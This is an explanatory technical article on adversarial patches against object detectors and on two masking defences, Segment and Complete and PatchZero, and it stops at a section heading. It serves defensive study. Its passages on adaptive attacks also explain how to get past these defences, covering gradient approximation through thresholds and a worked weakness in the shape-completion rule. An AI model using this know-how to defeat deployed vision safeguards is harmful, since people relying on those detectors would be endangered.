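# Detecting and masking adversarial patches before an object detector runs, and why masking models are tied to their training task

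## What is an adversarial patch, and why remove it before the detector runs?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a vision model fail. It can be a square pasted into a digital file or a sticker on a real table. Most other adversarial examples change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas a patch changes one region without that limit and leaves the rest of the image alone, so a person can usually see it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced patches that work on any scene. In their demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

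Later attacks targeted object detectors, the models that cars and surveillance systems use to locate people, vehicles and signs. One family of defences adds a second network, the patch segmenter, which labels each pixel as patch or not patch. The defence paints over the pixels labelled as patch, then runs the detector on the resulting image.

### What a detector outputs, and how to score it

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. One-stage detectors such as YOLO produce the whole list in a single pass. YOLO lays a grid over the image and predicts several boxes for each grid cell. For each box, the network outputs an "objectness" value, which estimates whether an object is there, and a probability for each class given that one is. The box's score is the product of the two (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019, *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial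 Robustness for Object Detection*). Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box.

Evaluators decide whether a predicted box is correct using intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The usual threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. For example, a box of exactly the right size has an IoU of 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

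Average precision (AP) then summarises the whole list of detections for one class. The procedure in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) ranks the detections by confidence and computes recall and precision at each step down the list. Recall is the share of real objects found so far, and precision is the share of detections so far that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes as the standard way to report results for many classes.

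Papers report AP in two ways that give very different numbers for the same detector, so their results may not be directly comparable. Some use a single IoU threshold of 0.5. According to the survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), the COCO dataset introduced a stricter measure, which averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which presents a masking defence, reports 49.2% averaged AP and 76.4% AP at 0.5 for the same unattacked Faster R-CNN on the same images.

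A patch can lower these scores by removing correct detections or by adding false ones with high confidence. Saha and colleagues wanted to measure only the first effect, so they deleted any false boxes that overlapped the patch before computing mAP. Most papers do not separate the two effects.

### The attack as an optimisation

Training a detector means holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights until the loss, a measure of error, goes down. A patch attack runs the same machinery the other way: the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts pixels until the loss goes up. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, another masking defence, write the problem as

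$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(h(A(x, l, P));\, y\big)$$

Here *x* is the clean image, *A* pastes the patch *P* into it at location *l*, *h* is the detector, *y* contains the true boxes and classes, and ε is the most any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and Liu and colleagues set ε to 1, so this limit has no effect.

The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each patch pixel, then moves every pixel a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss:

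$$P^{t+1} = \Pi\big(P^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{P^t} \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back into it, and the loop repeats. Liu and colleagues used 200 steps of size 0.01, enough to move a pixel value across its whole range twice. On COCO images, a 100×100 patch made this way reduced the mAP at 0.5 of an undefended Faster R-CNN from 49.0% to 14.4%.

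The attacker's choice of loss determines how the detector fails. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes appearing patches as disguised to resemble a normal target object. Liu and colleagues maximise the detector's entire training loss, which targets neither outcome specifically, and their example images show both spurious boxes and missing objects. Saha and colleagues wanted only to hide objects, so they left objectness alone and attacked only the class probability where the target object was.

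Patches also differ in how many images they must work on. The formula above produces an image-specific patch, made for one picture and one position. A universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, so the attacker optimises the average result over many training images. Brown and colleagues also averaged over random positions, rotations and sizes. Image-specific attacks are stronger because the attacker can fit every pixel to the scene, so they are a harder test of a defence. The difference can be small, though. When Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 one image at a time, mAP fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A universal patch for each class, tested on images outside its training set, lowered mAP by almost the same amount, from 76.85% to 56.24%.

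Printed patches are also harder to use, because the camera's distance and angle and the lighting change the pixels that reach the detector. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of patch under varied conditions and found that the attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with the detector's AP rising from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app whose model they had not trained against, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the frame. A digital test, in which the attacker controls the pixels exactly, is therefore usually the worst case for the detector and a weaker guide to how often a real sticker would succeed.

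### Why a small patch does damage at a distance

Brown and colleagues expected patches to have a limited effect on detectors. A classifier must pick one label for the whole image, so a patch can fool it by being the most conspicuous thing in view. A detector labels each region, so they predicted that it would detect a toaster patch as a toaster and that its labels for the rest of the image would not change.

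Saha and colleagues, however, showed that a patch can work without touching any object of the class under attack. Their patch sat in the top-left corner of a 416×416 image and covered less than 6% of it, yet it produced the 20-point fall in mAP given above. For trains and aeroplanes, the fall was nearly 35 points. A plain white square or a square of random noise in the same corner did no harm, so the optimised pattern caused the fall, not the mere presence of an odd object.

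Each unit in a convolutional network responds to a part of the input called its receptive field, which grows with every layer. In YOLO's last layer, it spans the entire image, so a patch in one corner can affect the score of every box. A designer can't simply limit the receptive field, because an object's surroundings are good evidence about what it is. When Saha and colleagues tried this by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers, accuracy on clean images was poor.

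If most of the harm happens outside the patch, then painting over the patch should restore detection well beyond the area it covers. Xu and colleagues tested this using the patch's true location, which a real defence would not know. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, 120×120 patches reduced AP from 49.2% to 6.5%. Masking exactly those pixels raised it to 43.0%, recovering about 85% of the loss. Part of the remaining loss is probably unavoidable, because some patches landed on top of objects, and painting over a patch still leaves the object beneath it hidden.

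### Mask, fill, detect

A masking defence has three steps. The patch segmenter reads the image and gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch; a threshold, 0.5 in both Segment and Complete and PatchZero, turns these probabilities into a mask of ones and zeros. Next, the defence replaces the masked pixels. With *M* for the mask and *c* for the filling colour, the cleaned image is

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - M) + c \odot M$$

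where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Segment and Complete fills with black, PatchZero with the average pixel value of the dataset. The last step is to run the base model, the detector under protection, on the cleaned image with its weights unchanged.

The obvious alternative to removing the patch is adversarial training, which retrains the detector itself on attacked images. This takes a lot of computation because every training step requires a fresh attack on a large model. Liu and colleagues needed about 32 hours per pass through COCO on ten GPUs, and they made ten passes. The resulting detector scored 40.2% mAP on clean images, down from 49.0%, and only 18.6% under 100×100 patches, compared with 14.4% for an undefended detector. When Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training on PASCAL VOC, it lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, but the detector reached just 16.8% AP under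 attack, far below the 43.0% possible with a perfect mask.

Masking avoids retraining the detector. The segmenter is a much smaller network than the detector, and in principle the same segmenter can be used with any detector. On an image without a patch, it should return an empty mask, leaving the detector's output unchanged. However, the segmenter has to run on every image, and its mistakes affect what the detector receives. If it misses a patch, the patch reaches the detector intact, and if it flags something that isn't a patch, part of the scene is erased.

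### From hand-made filters to networks that label pixels

The first defences of this type used hand-written rules to find patches, rather than learning what a patch looks like. Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, smooths any region where abrupt pixel changes are concentrated, because patches are full of them. Hayes's digital watermarking defence uses a classifier's saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the decision, and covers regions where that influence is unnaturally dense. Both defences were built for classifiers, and both depend on a property that an attacker may be able to suppress and that some harmless things share. Foliage and printed text, for example, also have abrupt pixel changes.

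Learned segmenters are trained on examples instead of following a rule. Their training images contain patches pasted at known positions, and the network learns to recover those positions. This task is semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class label, so existing network designs for it could be reused. All of these designs must combine information over a wide area to recognise what a region is, but doing so blurs the region's boundary.

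Segment and Complete uses U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed to trace cells in microscope images. Its first half, the encoder, alternates convolutions with pooling steps. Each pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 block, which halves the width and height of the feature map, and the network doubles the number of features to compensate. By the end of the encoder, the map is coarse, but each position summarises a large area of the image. The second half, the decoder, gradually enlarges the map. At every size, skip connections give the decoder a copy of the encoder's feature map from the same level, which supplies the fine detail lost in pooling. In patch detection, the coarse maps can indicate that a region has the texture of a patch, while the copied maps supply its edges. U-Net also needs little training data; Ronneberger and colleagues had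 30 annotated images for one of their tasks.

PatchZero uses PSPNet, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues introduced in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (2016). Their motivating example was a boat on a river that an earlier network had labelled a car, because the boat looked like one and the network made too little use of the water around it. PSPNet computes a feature map at one eighth of the image's resolution, then averages it within each cell of four grids: 1×1 (the whole image), 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6. It enlarges these four summaries to the size of the feature map and stacks them onto it. A final convolution then labels each pixel using both the local features and the summaries. On a benchmark with 150 categories, averaging over the four grids raised the mean IoU between predicted and true regions from 37.2% to 41.7%, compared with 40.1% when averaging over the whole image alone.

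Either network needs a training signal, and for a yes-or-no label the usual one is binary cross-entropy. Write *M* for a pixel's true label (1 for patch, 0 for clean) and *p* for the predicted probability of patch. The pixel's penalty is

$$-\big[M \log p + (1 - M)\log(1 - p)\big]$$

and the loss adds this up over all pixels. Only one of the two terms is ever active. For a true patch pixel, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.7, and a prediction of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The loss concerns pixels and nothing else. It contains no term for whether the detector behind the mask finds its objects again.

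### Attackers who know about the mask

So far the attacker has optimised the patch against the base model alone. This is a non-adaptive attack, which is easier to defend against because the attacker has not tried to stop the segmenter from masking the patch. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the whole defence and optimises the patch against the segmenter and detector together, to find one that the segmenter misses and that still causes the detector to make errors.

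An attacker can get around the threshold by approximating its gradients. Gradients measure how the final loss responds to a small change in a pixel, and the attacker needs them to improve the patch. A threshold is flat nearly everywhere, so moving a pixel's patch probability from 0.70 to 0.71 leaves the mask unchanged, and the gradient through the mask is zero. The attacker therefore keeps the real threshold when running the defence forward, but replaces it with a smooth curve of similar shape when computing gradients. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but point in a useful direction. Xu and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, and credit the general method to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Liu and colleagues pass the gradient through as if the threshold were absent, which Xu and colleagues believe makes the attack weaker. The choice of method affects how to interpret the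 results, because a score under adaptive attack only shows how a defence did against the best attack its testers could devise.

Local gradient smoothing is much less effective against adaptive attacks than non-adaptive ones. Liu and colleagues tested it on COCO with 100×100 patches. Under a non-adaptive attack, it raised the detector's mAP from 14.4% to 35.2%, but under an adaptive attack the defended detector reached only 15.9%. Smoothing also lowered mAP on clean images by six points. Xu and colleagues write that later work proved both early filters ineffective.

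Learned defences have not always beaten hand-made rules. In the non-adaptive tests of Zheng and colleagues, which covered 11 detectors and many kinds of hiding patch, local gradient smoothing averaged 71.6% AP at 0.5 on people, up from 30.7% without a defence. Segment and Complete averaged 60.9%. Local gradient smoothing, the older hand-made filter, proved weak only under adaptive attack, where the attacker just had to add a loss term that favours smooth patches. Segment and Complete was also easy to bypass in those adaptive tests, although Liu and colleagues had found otherwise in their own.

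## How does Segment and Complete find and cover a patch with a U-Net?

Segment and Complete builds its mask in two stages. A U-Net first marks the pixels that look like part of a patch. An attacker who knows about the network can make it miss some of them, so a second algorithm, which Liu and colleagues call shape completion, expands the marks to cover every square that could plausibly have produced them. Shape completion has no learned weights, and it assumes that the attacker places one square patch in each image. The defence then paints the covered squares black and runs the detector on the result.

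### Training the segmenter on ready-made patches

The U-Net's training begins with ordinary supervised learning. Liu and colleagues made 55,000 attacked images from COCO by pasting a 100×100 patch into each and optimising it against a Faster R-CNN detector. They made another 55,000 from xView, a dataset of overhead imagery, and trained a separate segmenter for each dataset. They chose where to paste each patch, so they didn't have to draw the correct masks by hand. From each set, they used 50,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation.

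Training minimises the pixel-by-pixel cross-entropy described earlier, summed over the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x_{\text{adv}}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),\, M\big)$$

Here *PS* is the patch segmenter, θ its weights, *x*<sub>adv</sub> an attacked image and *M* the true mask. A network trained only on attacked images could learn to find a patch in every image. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues gave each attacked image a 30% chance of being replaced by its clean original, whose true mask is empty.

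The network is narrow. Its first layer computes 16 feature maps ("sixteen initial filters" in the paper), and the number doubles at each pooling step. The same group used 64 initial filters for a later test on photographs. The number of weights in a convolution is proportional to its input maps multiplied by its output maps, so the 16-filter version has about a sixteenth as many weights as the 64-filter one. It also trains quickly, taking about three hours on a single GPU for five passes through the images, which were cropped and resized to 500×500.

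The segmenter alone gives little protection against an adaptive attack. When Liu and colleagues optimised 100×100 patches against the segmenter and the detector together, the detector's mAP on COCO was 18.7%, compared with 14.4% with no defence. A likely reason is that all 55,000 training patches came from an attack that ignored the segmenter, so none were designed to evade it.

### Self adversarial training

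The remedy is to show the segmenter such patches. Liu and colleagues apply adversarial training to the segmenter instead of the detector and call it self adversarial training. It consists of two nested optimisations. The inner one holds the segmenter's weights fixed and looks for the patch that the segmenter labels worst:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{self}}(x,l) = \arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\, M\big)$$

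The notation and the solver, 200 steps of projected gradient descent, are the same as in the attack on the detector. The attack can raise the loss by making patch pixels look clean to the network or by making clean pixels near the patch look like part of it.

The outer optimisation then adjusts the weights to label these patches correctly while still leaving clean images alone:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(x),\, \mathbf{0}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,\hat{P}_{\text{self}})),\, M\big) \Big]$$

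The symbol 𝔼 means an average, over images in the first term and over images and patch locations in the second, and **0** is the empty mask. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so errors on clean images carry 30% of the weight and errors on attacked images 70%. As the network's weights change during training, the patches that fool it also change, so it keeps training on new ones.

Neither formula contains the true boxes and classes, *y*, or the detector, *h*. Any collection of photographs will therefore do as training data, because the only label needed is the patch's position, which the trainer picks. Training also takes much less computation, because each attack step runs through a small U-Net instead of a large detector. The U-Net was trained for a single pass over COCO, which took about eight hours on ten GPUs. Adversarial training of the detector took four times as long per pass on the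 same machine, even though it used only 30 attack steps per image instead of 200.

A patch made in this way only has to fool the segmenter, whereas an adaptive attacker's patch must also harm the detector. In this respect, the segmenter trains against less constrained patches than it will face. Liu and colleagues write that the procedure makes the network better at detecting any "patch-like" area. The term is fairly specific here, since the training patches are squares whose pixels can take any value.

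Segment and Complete also describes self adversarial training as independent of the detector. That is true of this step, but the segmenter as a whole still depends on a detector because it had already learned from 55,000 patches optimised against one Faster R-CNN. The paper later uses the same segmenter in front of a different detector, SSD, without retraining it.

### From a damaged mask to a complete square

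Even after this training, an attacker may be able to hide part of a patch from the segmenter. If the segmenter marks 70% of a 100×100 patch, 3,000 adversarial pixels still reach the detector. But a defender who knows the patch is square can work out roughly where the unmarked pixels are.

Shape completion needs a measure of how far the segmenter's mask is from the truth, and Liu and colleagues use the Hamming distance. This is simply the number of pixels on which two masks disagree, whether because one missed a patch pixel or because it marked a clean one. They divide the distance by the area of the patch, *s*² for a patch with sides of *s* pixels, and call the largest ratio they will tolerate γ. The property they want is

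$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}_{PS},\, M)}{s^2} \le \gamma \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \hat{M}_{SC} \text{ covers all of } M$$

where the first mask is the segmenter's output, *M* is the truth, and the last mask is the output of shape completion.

The algorithm considers every possible position of an *s*×*s* square in the image. It keeps each square whose distance from the segmenter's mask, divided by *s*², is at most γ, and masks the union of the squares it keeps. If the true patch meets this threshold, it is one of those squares, so the union is guaranteed to contain it. No smaller mask would give the same guarantee, because any of the kept squares might be the real patch. Choosing only the best-fitting square would erase less of the scene, but if it were a few pixels off, a strip of the patch would remain.

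The distance for any candidate square is easy to calculate. Let *N* be the number of pixels marked in the whole image and *K* the number of those that fall inside the square. The square contains *s*² − *K* pixels that the segmenter did not mark, and there are *N* − *K* marked pixels outside it, so

$$d_H = s^2 + N - 2K$$

Only *K* changes from one position to the next, but counting it from scratch each time would still be slow. A 100×100 square has 160,801 possible positions in a 500×500 image, and counting 10,000 pixels at each one takes about 1.6 billion look-ups.

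Cumulative sums avoid the repetition. The algorithm first builds a table *C* in which the entry for row *i* and column *j* is the number of marked pixels in the rectangle between the image's top-left corner and that point. It fills the table by running totals, once down the columns and once along the rows. After that, the count inside any square takes four look-ups. For a square whose top-left pixel is at row *a* and column *b*:

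$$K = C_{a+s-1,\,b+s-1} - C_{a-1,\,b+s-1} - C_{a+s-1,\,b-1} + C_{a-1,\,b-1}$$

The two subtractions remove the areas above and to the left of the square, and the last term adds back their overlap, which was subtracted twice. The algorithm uses the same method to find the union of the squares it has kept. It makes a map with a 1 at the top-left corner of each kept square, then builds a second table of cumulative sums from that map. For each pixel, four look-ups in this table count the corners in the *s*×*s* block that extends up and to the left from that pixel, and the pixel belongs to the final mask if the count is at least one. The total work is therefore proportional to the number of pixels in the image, whatever the size of the patch.

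### Choosing how much error to tolerate

The method is very sensitive to γ. If γ is too low, no square qualifies and the patch stays in the image. If it is too high, too many squares qualify and the mask spreads across the scene. A value of 1 would black out the whole image even if the segmenter marked nothing, because an empty mask differs from any square by exactly *s*² pixels.

Liu and colleagues therefore start with a strict value and relax it until some square qualifies:

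$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,t-1}, \qquad t = 1, 2, \dots, 15$$

The first five values are about 0.10, 0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and 0.78, and the fifteenth is 0.994. The search stops at the first value that gives a non-empty mask. If all fifteen give an empty mask, the defence treats the image as having no patch.

Suppose a patch has a known size of 100×100, and the segmenter marks 7,000 of its 10,000 pixels and another 500 pixels elsewhere in the image. For the square at the patch's true position, *N* is 7,500 and *K* is 7,000, so the distance is 10,000 + 7,500 − 14,000 = 3,500, or 0.35 of the patch's area. At the first step, γ is 0.10 and no square qualifies, because even a square containing all 7,500 marked pixels would have a ratio of 0.25. At the second step, γ is 0.37, so the true square qualifies and the final mask covers the whole patch.

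The mask also covers some pixels outside the patch, and how many depends on where the 3,000 missed pixels were. Any square containing at least 6,900 marked pixels also qualifies at the second step. If the misses were scattered evenly, a square moved sideways by one pixel loses about 70 marked pixels and still qualifies, but one moved by two pixels loses too many. The mask is then the patch plus a border one pixel wide. If the misses instead formed a solid strip 30 pixels deep along the bottom edge, the marked pixels are consistent with a patch that extends either below or above the marked block. Squares covering either possibility qualify, so the mask grows to roughly 130×100 pixels.

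In practice the defender doesn't know the size of the patch, so Liu and colleagues run the same procedure for several assumed sizes and combine the results. The sizes are 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels for xView, with 125 added for COCO. These lists include every square size used in their tests, so the correct size was always among the candidates. For patches that may not be square, they add the segmenter's mask to the completed one, so that completion can only add to what the network found.

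Segment and Complete chose the three numbers in its schedule by trying 48 combinations on 200 xView images under adaptive attack. With the other two numbers at their final values, stopping the search after five steps gave 15.2% mAP against 100×100 patches, while stopping after ten or fifteen gave 17.5%. A five-step search never goes beyond a γ of 0.78, so if all the marks are inside the patch, it finds nothing when the segmenter has marked less than about a fifth of the patch's area. The improvement from a longer search suggests that the attacks sometimes left the segmenter marking only a fragment of the patch, although 200 images is a small sample.

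### Where the completion rule fails

Stopping at the first non-empty mask has a drawback when the patch size is unknown. Suppose again that the patch is 100×100, but the attacker hides everything except a solid 50×50 block in one corner. Liu and colleagues don't report this attack, and the calculation below simply applies their published rule.

One of the assumed sizes is 50. A 50×50 square placed on the marked block matches it exactly, so its distance is zero, it qualifies at the first step, and the search ends. The mask covers that block and a border of one or two pixels, but leaves nearly three quarters of the patch uncovered. The true 100×100 square has a ratio of 0.75 and would have qualified only at the fifth step.

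The guarantee still holds, because it covers only patches within the value of γ at which the search stopped, 0.10 in this case. But an attacker doesn't have to hide the whole patch, only make the visible part look like a smaller, complete one. If the defender had known that the size was 100, the search would have continued to the fifth step and covered the patch, but the mask would have been at least 150 pixels on each side.

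Liu and colleagues found that attackers adapt to shape completion. Patches optimised against the segmenter alone had noise spread over the whole square, while those optimised against the segmenter with shape completion had more structured noise. Liu and colleagues interpret this structure as an attempt to fool the completion algorithm, but their images don't establish whether it works by making the algorithm produce a smaller square.

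A second weakness is that shape completion assumes one patch per image. Since γ is always below 1, a square can qualify only if it contains more than half of all the marked pixels in the image. If an image contains two 100×100 patches, far apart, and the segmenter marks both perfectly, then for a square on either patch, *N* is 20,000 and *K* is 10,000, so the distance is 10,000 and the ratio is 1. No square of any assumed size does better. Shape completion therefore returns an empty mask after fifteen steps, and both patches reach the detector. The version for unknown shapes avoids this problem because it keeps the segmenter's own marks.

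The long search can also turn a small mistake into a larger one. If the segmenter wrongly marks a 2×2 block of pixels in an otherwise clean image, every 25×25 square containing that block qualifies at the last step, and together these squares black out an area of 48×48 pixels. This seems to have rarely been a problem in practice, since all 48 schedules gave nearly the same mAP on the clean xView validation images, 23.0% or 23.1%.

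### What the 2022 experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the full defence on 1,000 images from each dataset, measured mAP at 0.5, and repeated each attack three times with the patches in different random places. On COCO, non-adaptive 100×100 patches cut the detector's mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%. Segment and Complete raised it to 45.0%, recovering 88% of the loss, and did not change the score on clean images. On xView, patches of the same size cut mAP from 27.2% to 5.3%, and the defence raised it to 23.2%.

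Larger patches hide more of the scene, and the damage they did was harder to repair. With 125×125 patches on COCO, the defended detector reached 40.7%, up from 9.9%.

These conditions favoured the segmenter, because the test patches came from the same attack on the same detector as its first 55,000 training images, and the 100×100 patches were the same size as those in training. Two much cruder methods also did fairly well. JPEG compression before detection scored 37.2% on COCO, and spatial smoothing, which blends each pixel with its immediate neighbours, scored 38.1%. But both lowered the score on clean images by about three points and fell to around 18% under adaptive attack.

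The results looked strong at the time, and *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) studied Segment and Complete as one of two state-of-the-art defences. Zheng and colleagues later retested it, with much less favourable results.

Liu and colleagues measured what each part of the defence contributed by adding the parts one at a time and attacking each version adaptively. The table gives mAP at 0.5.

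| Version of the defence | COCO, 100×100 patches | xView, 75×75 patches |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| U-Net trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% | 13.6% |
| The same, with self adversarial training | 40.5% | 17.6% |
| The same, with shape completion as well | 44.0% | 23.0% |

On COCO, self adversarial training added 21.8 of the 29.6 points gained, while the ready-made patches added 4.3 and shape completion 3.5. On xView, the ready-made patches alone added 6.5 points, self adversarial training 4.0 and shape completion 5.4. With 100×100 patches on xView, shape completion contributed the most, at 6.7 points.

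Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets. Part of it may arise because they tuned the completion schedule on xView images and then used it unchanged on COCO. They never tested shape completion without self adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how much completion would help a weaker segmenter. They also designed the adaptive attacks used to produce these figures, and a better attack could change both the totals and each part's share.

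Three kinds of error remained. The segmenter occasionally missed a patch altogether, though Liu and colleagues describe this as very rare. Sometimes the patch had been covering an object, which stayed hidden. The defence itself also occasionally caused the detector to report an object where the patch had been, because a black rectangle looks like some of the things a COCO detector has learned to find, such as televisions, traffic lights and suitcases.

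They suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with random black blocks to stop these false reports. That would probably help, but it requires retraining the detector, which masking otherwise avoids. For faint patches that leave some of the original image visible, they suggest reconstructing the masked area instead of blacking it out.

### Testing on printed patches

All of these results involve patches pasted into image files. To test physical patches, Liu and colleagues used the dataset from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), which contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with mobile phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. Each photograph shows one patch, which generally fills about 2% of the picture.

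The patches are appearing attacks, each meant to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object, such as an apple, a cat or a suitcase. Braunegg and colleagues produced the 60 designs by making a round patch and a square patch for each kind of object against each of three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet.

APRICOT came with a box drawn around each patch, which is too coarse for training a segmenter. For example, the box around a round patch seen from an angle includes a lot of background. Liu and colleagues therefore produced APRICOT-Mask, which adds a pixel-level outline of the patch in every photograph. Three annotators drew the outlines, and the group reviewed them by hand. As far as the group knew, APRICOT-Mask was the first public dataset with pixel-level outlines of physical patches.

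Liu and colleagues trained a new, wider U-Net on the APRICOT photographs instead of reusing the segmenter trained on digital patches, because lighting and angle change how a patch looks in a photograph. APRICOT has a development set of 138 photographs showing six patches and a test set of 873 photographs showing the other 54, but no training set. They therefore used 742 photographs from the test set for training and the remaining 131 for validation, then measured the result on the development set. The two sets share no patches or photographers. But the same procedure produced all 60 patches, so the six used for evaluation were new to the U-Net but similar in kind to those it had trained on.

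The test measured the targeted attack success rate, as defined by Braunegg and colleagues. An attack succeeds if the detector reports the object that the patch was designed to imitate, with a confidence above 0.30 and a box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. The detector was a Faster R-CNN that the patches' makers had not attacked directly. Segment and Complete reduced the success rate from 7.97% without a defence to 2.17%.

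Those percentages represent very few photographs. Of the 138 photographs, 7.97% is eleven and 2.17% is three, so the whole improvement is eight photographs. Out of the same 138, local gradient smoothing's 5.07% corresponds to seven successful attacks and spatial smoothing's 7.25% to ten. The detector that had undergone adversarial training did slightly worse than the undefended one, at 8.7%, or one more photograph.

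If each photograph were an independent trial, three successes in 138 would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 6%, and eleven with a rate of about 4% to 14%. But the photographs are not independent, because they show only six patches, an average of 23 times each. One or two unusually effective designs could therefore account for most of the eleven successes. The direction of the result is encouraging, but the data are too limited to estimate precisely how much the defence helps, or to rank it firmly above local gradient smoothing, which let through only four more attacks.

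The undefended detector resisted the attack in 127 of the 138 photographs, so the defence could improve the result in only 11. The targeted measure also doesn't count many of the errors that these patches cause. When Braunegg and colleagues ran their own Faster R-CNN on all the photographs, 11% of the patches produced the intended object, while 38% produced a false detection of some kind. If a patch meant to produce an apple makes the detector report a kite, the attack counts as a failure. It would also count as a failure if the detector mistook the black mask for a television, unless the patch was meant to produce a television. APRICOT doesn't label the real objects in its scenes, so it was impossible to calculate mAP or check whether masking restored objects that a patch had caused the detector to miss.

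## How does PatchZero do the job with a PSPNet?

Segment and Complete repairs a damaged mask by assuming that the patch is square. PatchZero, which Xu and colleagues developed at almost the same time, assumes nothing about the patch's shape or size. It uses a PSPNet, which is larger than Segment and Complete's U-Net, then widens the resulting mask by a few pixels and fills the masked area with the dataset's average colour instead of black. Xu and colleagues make every training patch by attacking the base model, while Liu and colleagues finish training Segment and Complete's U-Net by attacking the U-Net alone.

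### From image to mask

The segmenter is a PSPNet built on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. It starts with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it already has filters for edges and textures before it trains on patches. An earlier version of the paper, *Task-agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), says PSPNet was chosen because it is simple and its four pooling grids suit patches of different sizes.

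A 120×120 patch in a 500×375 image shows how the grids might help. The patch covers about 8% of the image. The 1×1 grid averages the whole image, so the patch contributes only about 8% of that average. A cell of the 6×6 grid measures about 83×62 pixels, so the patch can fill a whole cell and determine its average.

The method depends on patch pixels looking different from photographed ones. Xu and colleagues contrast patches with doctored photographs, where a forger usually pastes in a piece of another natural image. An attacker instead computes a patch from a model's gradients, which gives it strong and unusual textures. Xu and colleagues argue that a patch needs such textures to be effective. The argument is weaker for naturalistic patches, which attackers constrain to look like ordinary pictures.

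After thresholding at 0.5, the mask covers most patches well but sometimes misses pixels along the border. PSPNet's design may contribute to this, because each position on its feature map corresponds to an 8×8 block of pixels and the network lacks U-Net's skip connections.

Xu and colleagues correct the mask's border with morphological dilation, which adds to the mask every pixel within a short distance of it. They describe the distance only as "a few pixels". If it were three, a perfect 120×120 mask would grow to 126×126 and erase an area about 10% larger than the patch.

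Dilation is a much weaker correction than shape completion. If the segmenter misses a strip 30 pixels deep along one edge of the patch, a three-pixel dilation covers three of those 30 rows, while shape completion can cover them all. But PatchZero does not depend on the number or shape of the patches. In an image with two patches, where shape completion can return an empty mask, dilation adds a border to each. It also magnifies mistakes less, because one wrongly marked pixel becomes a 7×7 block rather than a large square.

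### Why the average colour becomes zero

PatchZero uses the fill equation given earlier, where *M* is 1 on masked pixels, and sets the fill colour *c* to the dataset's average pixel value, $\bar{x}$.

Vision networks usually normalise an image before processing it. They subtract the dataset's average from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation, σ. For a masked pixel, the result is

$$\frac{\bar{x} - \bar{x}}{\sigma} = 0$$

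which is where the name PatchZero comes from. As an illustration, suppose that one colour channel has an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A black pixel then enters the network as −1.8, a fully bright one as 2.2, and a pixel with the average value as 0.

Zero is a useful value because the network's first layer computes weighted sums of the pixels, and a zero adds nothing to a sum whatever its weight. The layer therefore gives the same output at every position well inside the masked area. Black pixels also produce a uniform output there, but they enter every sum as strongly negative values. Many convolutional networks also surround each image with a border of zeros, so they have already processed blank areas of this kind during training.

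The rectangle's edges still contrast with the scene, however, so a detector could mistake it for an object, as sometimes happened with the black rectangles in Segment and Complete. Xu and colleagues don't report comparing average colour with black, so their results don't show how much the choice of fill matters.

### Training in two stages

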